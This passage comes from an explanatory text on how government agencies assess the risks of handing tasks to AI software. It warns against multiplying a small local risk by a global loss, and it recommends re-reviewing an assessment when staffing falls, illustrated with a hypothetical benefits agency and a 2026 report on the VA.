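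A bigger mistake is to multiply the chance of a local failure by the size of a global loss. If the officials multiplied their 0.75% risk by the value of humanity's whole future, they would reject the back-injury step, and by similar reasoning they would reject software that drafts letters. If they get the same answer for every step, however small, they have probably made this mistake. They should multiply the global loss only by the chance that their agency's step would help to cause it. That chance may be tiny, but it isn't zero if many agencies are handing the same work to the same supplier, which no single agency can tell from its own records.

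Finally, an assessment can remain in force after the facts behind it have changed. The Canadian tool requires departments to review their answers on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. For delegation, staffing changes should also trigger a review. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that in July 2026 officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs said AI would not replace its claims processors, while Democrats worried about staffing levels. Suppose the benefits agency approves the back-injury step on the understanding that 12 caseworkers will stay in practice, and five leave over the next two years without being replaced. The software and its scope are unchanged, so a rule covering only those would not trigger a review. A written minimum of ten caseworkers would have triggered one when the third person left.
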